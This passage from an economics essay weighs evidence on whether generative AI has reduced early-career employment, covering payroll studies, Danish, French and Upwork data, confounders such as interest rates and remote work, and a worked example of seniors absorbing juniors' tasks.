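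The timing is also surprising, because junior employment began to fall in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. If they expected too much, the fall could be temporary. But Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that the firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years.

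But another of Hosseini and Lichtinger's results doesn't fit this account well. They tracked junior employment before and after each firm first advertised for AI staff. It didn't decline before the advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was down 8% after two years. If firms had cut hiring in early 2023 because of their expectations, those that first advertised for AI staff in 2024 should already have had fewer juniors by then.

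Humlum and Vestergaard reached the opposite conclusion about employers that adopted AI in Denmark. They, too, found that early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations. But it had changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces, even where the employer also provided a company chatbot and training.

This is good evidence that employers who encouraged chatbot use in 2023 and 2024 did not cause the Danish decline. It is weaker evidence that AI played no role, since many workers used chatbots without their employer's encouragement. The data also end in December 2024, before the fall in hiring that Denmark's central bank found at small firms.

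The two studies also define adoption very differently. Telling staff they may use ChatGPT changes a firm less than recruiting people to build AI into its work. But the American adopters have about five times as many employees as other firms and are concentrated in information and professional services, so they may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors.

### Work bought by the task

Freelance platforms are a useful comparison because clients there pay for individual pieces of work, so a client who can do the work with AI doesn't have to dismiss anyone or find them other work. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the platform Upwork. After ChatGPT's launch, freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less than those in less affected ones.

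A good record on the platform did not protect freelancers, and the best may have lost more than others. In the American payroll data, by contrast, experienced workers did well. They may have done better because they have other tasks to turn to, unlike a freelancer who sells only translations or product descriptions. The study covers only the first months after ChatGPT's release and can't show whether freelancers found work elsewhere.

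### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work had spread. Any of these could have reduced junior hiring in office jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, its share of remote work and its share of college graduates. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

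| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| College graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead checked how adopters had responded to surprise rate changes between 2015 and 2021. Adopters had not cut jobs more than other firms after surprise increases, but those changes were small compared with the increases of 2022 and 2023.

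Remote work could hurt young people if they learn less when experienced colleagues aren't nearby. Its effect is hard to separate from AI's because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this point about the French results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, but those jobs include bank tellers, whose numbers were already falling because of online banking. They acknowledge that research using online profiles and job advertisements found a much weaker link between AI and junior hiring after accounting for remote work. When they repeated that analysis on payroll data, the link remained.

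Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors at the same firm, which controls for anything that affects both equally. Remote work could still distort the comparison if it mainly affects juniors, because firms with more remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI.

Adjusting for education weakens the result most, cutting the gap in half. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. But even in occupations with few graduates, exposed jobs did worse than others, so education isn't the whole explanation.

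Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. It has since fallen by about another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction after over-hiring should have stopped once employment was back to normal. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference to the results.

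The decline in these figures didn't speed up when ChatGPT appeared, which is a problem for the AI explanation. The loss was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 and another 17 points by June 2026, or about 5 points a year in both periods. For AI to be the main cause of the later loss, its effect would have to have begun just as the earlier correction ended, and reduced employment at about the same pace. That is possible, since AI use was growing quickly, but a continuous trend with some other cause would look the same.

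The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which leaves out most very small businesses.

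Employers' explanations don't settle whether AI is causing job cuts. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

### One response seen from two sides

Studies of employed workers find that they use AI and shift to other tasks, while payroll studies find that firms hire fewer young people. Both findings can reflect the same decision by an employer. Suppose a firm has ten seniors and ten juniors who each work 40 hours a week. The juniors spend half their time on research and half on other work. With AI, a senior can do four hours of a junior's research in one hour, and each senior also saves two hours a week on their own drafting.

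Two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them. The remaining eight take over all the other work, which leaves them 120 hours for research instead of 200. The seniors do the rest of the research, which would have taken the juniors 80 hours, in a total of 20 hours, or two hours each.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors employed | 10 | 10 |
| Juniors employed | 10 | 8 |
| Hours juniors spend on research | 200 | 120 |
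| Hours juniors spend on other work | 200 | 200 |
| Hours seniors spend on research with AI | 0 | 20 |
| Hours saved on seniors' own drafting | 0 | 20 |

A survey of the seniors would find that AI saves them two hours a week, which they spend on another task, and that their hours and pay haven't changed. Payroll records would show that junior employment fell 20%. The saved time did not protect jobs at this firm because the seniors used it to do the juniors' work.

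This is a milder version of the earlier law firm example, in which a senior takes back all of a junior's tasks. The order of events can be hard to establish because the seniors' tasks change only when the juniors leave, so reallocation and job loss happen together.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found some evidence that junior jobs are losing AI-exposed tasks at firms that adopted AI. They used a language model to identify the tasks in about 355,000 job advertisements from 1,000 firms, then compared advertisements from before and after ChatGPT's release. At adopting firms, tasks one standard deviation more exposed to AI became about 4 percentage points less common in junior advertisements, relative to other firms. They became about 2 points more common in senior advertisements, but that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between juniors and seniors is only just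 significant, and it is not significant at the 5% level when the comparison is limited to the same occupation within a firm.

The seniors' side is still missing, since job advertisements don't cover existing staff, and AI may now do some of the research with hardly any help from seniors. To find out, researchers would have to record who does each task, with and without AI, at firms that hire fewer juniors. The likely explanations predict different results:

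| Why the firm hires fewer juniors | Tasks that juniors used to do | Seniors' time |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors use AI to do them | Done as often as before | More time on these tasks, with AI |
| AI does them almost alone | Done as often as before | Little change |
| Customers buy less | Done less often | Little change, or less work overall |
| Juniors learn too little when working remotely | Done as often as before | More time on these tasks, with or without AI |

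An experiment would be more convincing. A large firm could give AI agents to the senior staff of randomly chosen teams a few months before its yearly graduate recruitment, track how everyone spends their time, and count how many graduates each team asks for. If seniors with agents took on more of the juniors' tasks than seniors without them, and their teams asked for fewer graduates, that would be evidence that the agents caused both changes.
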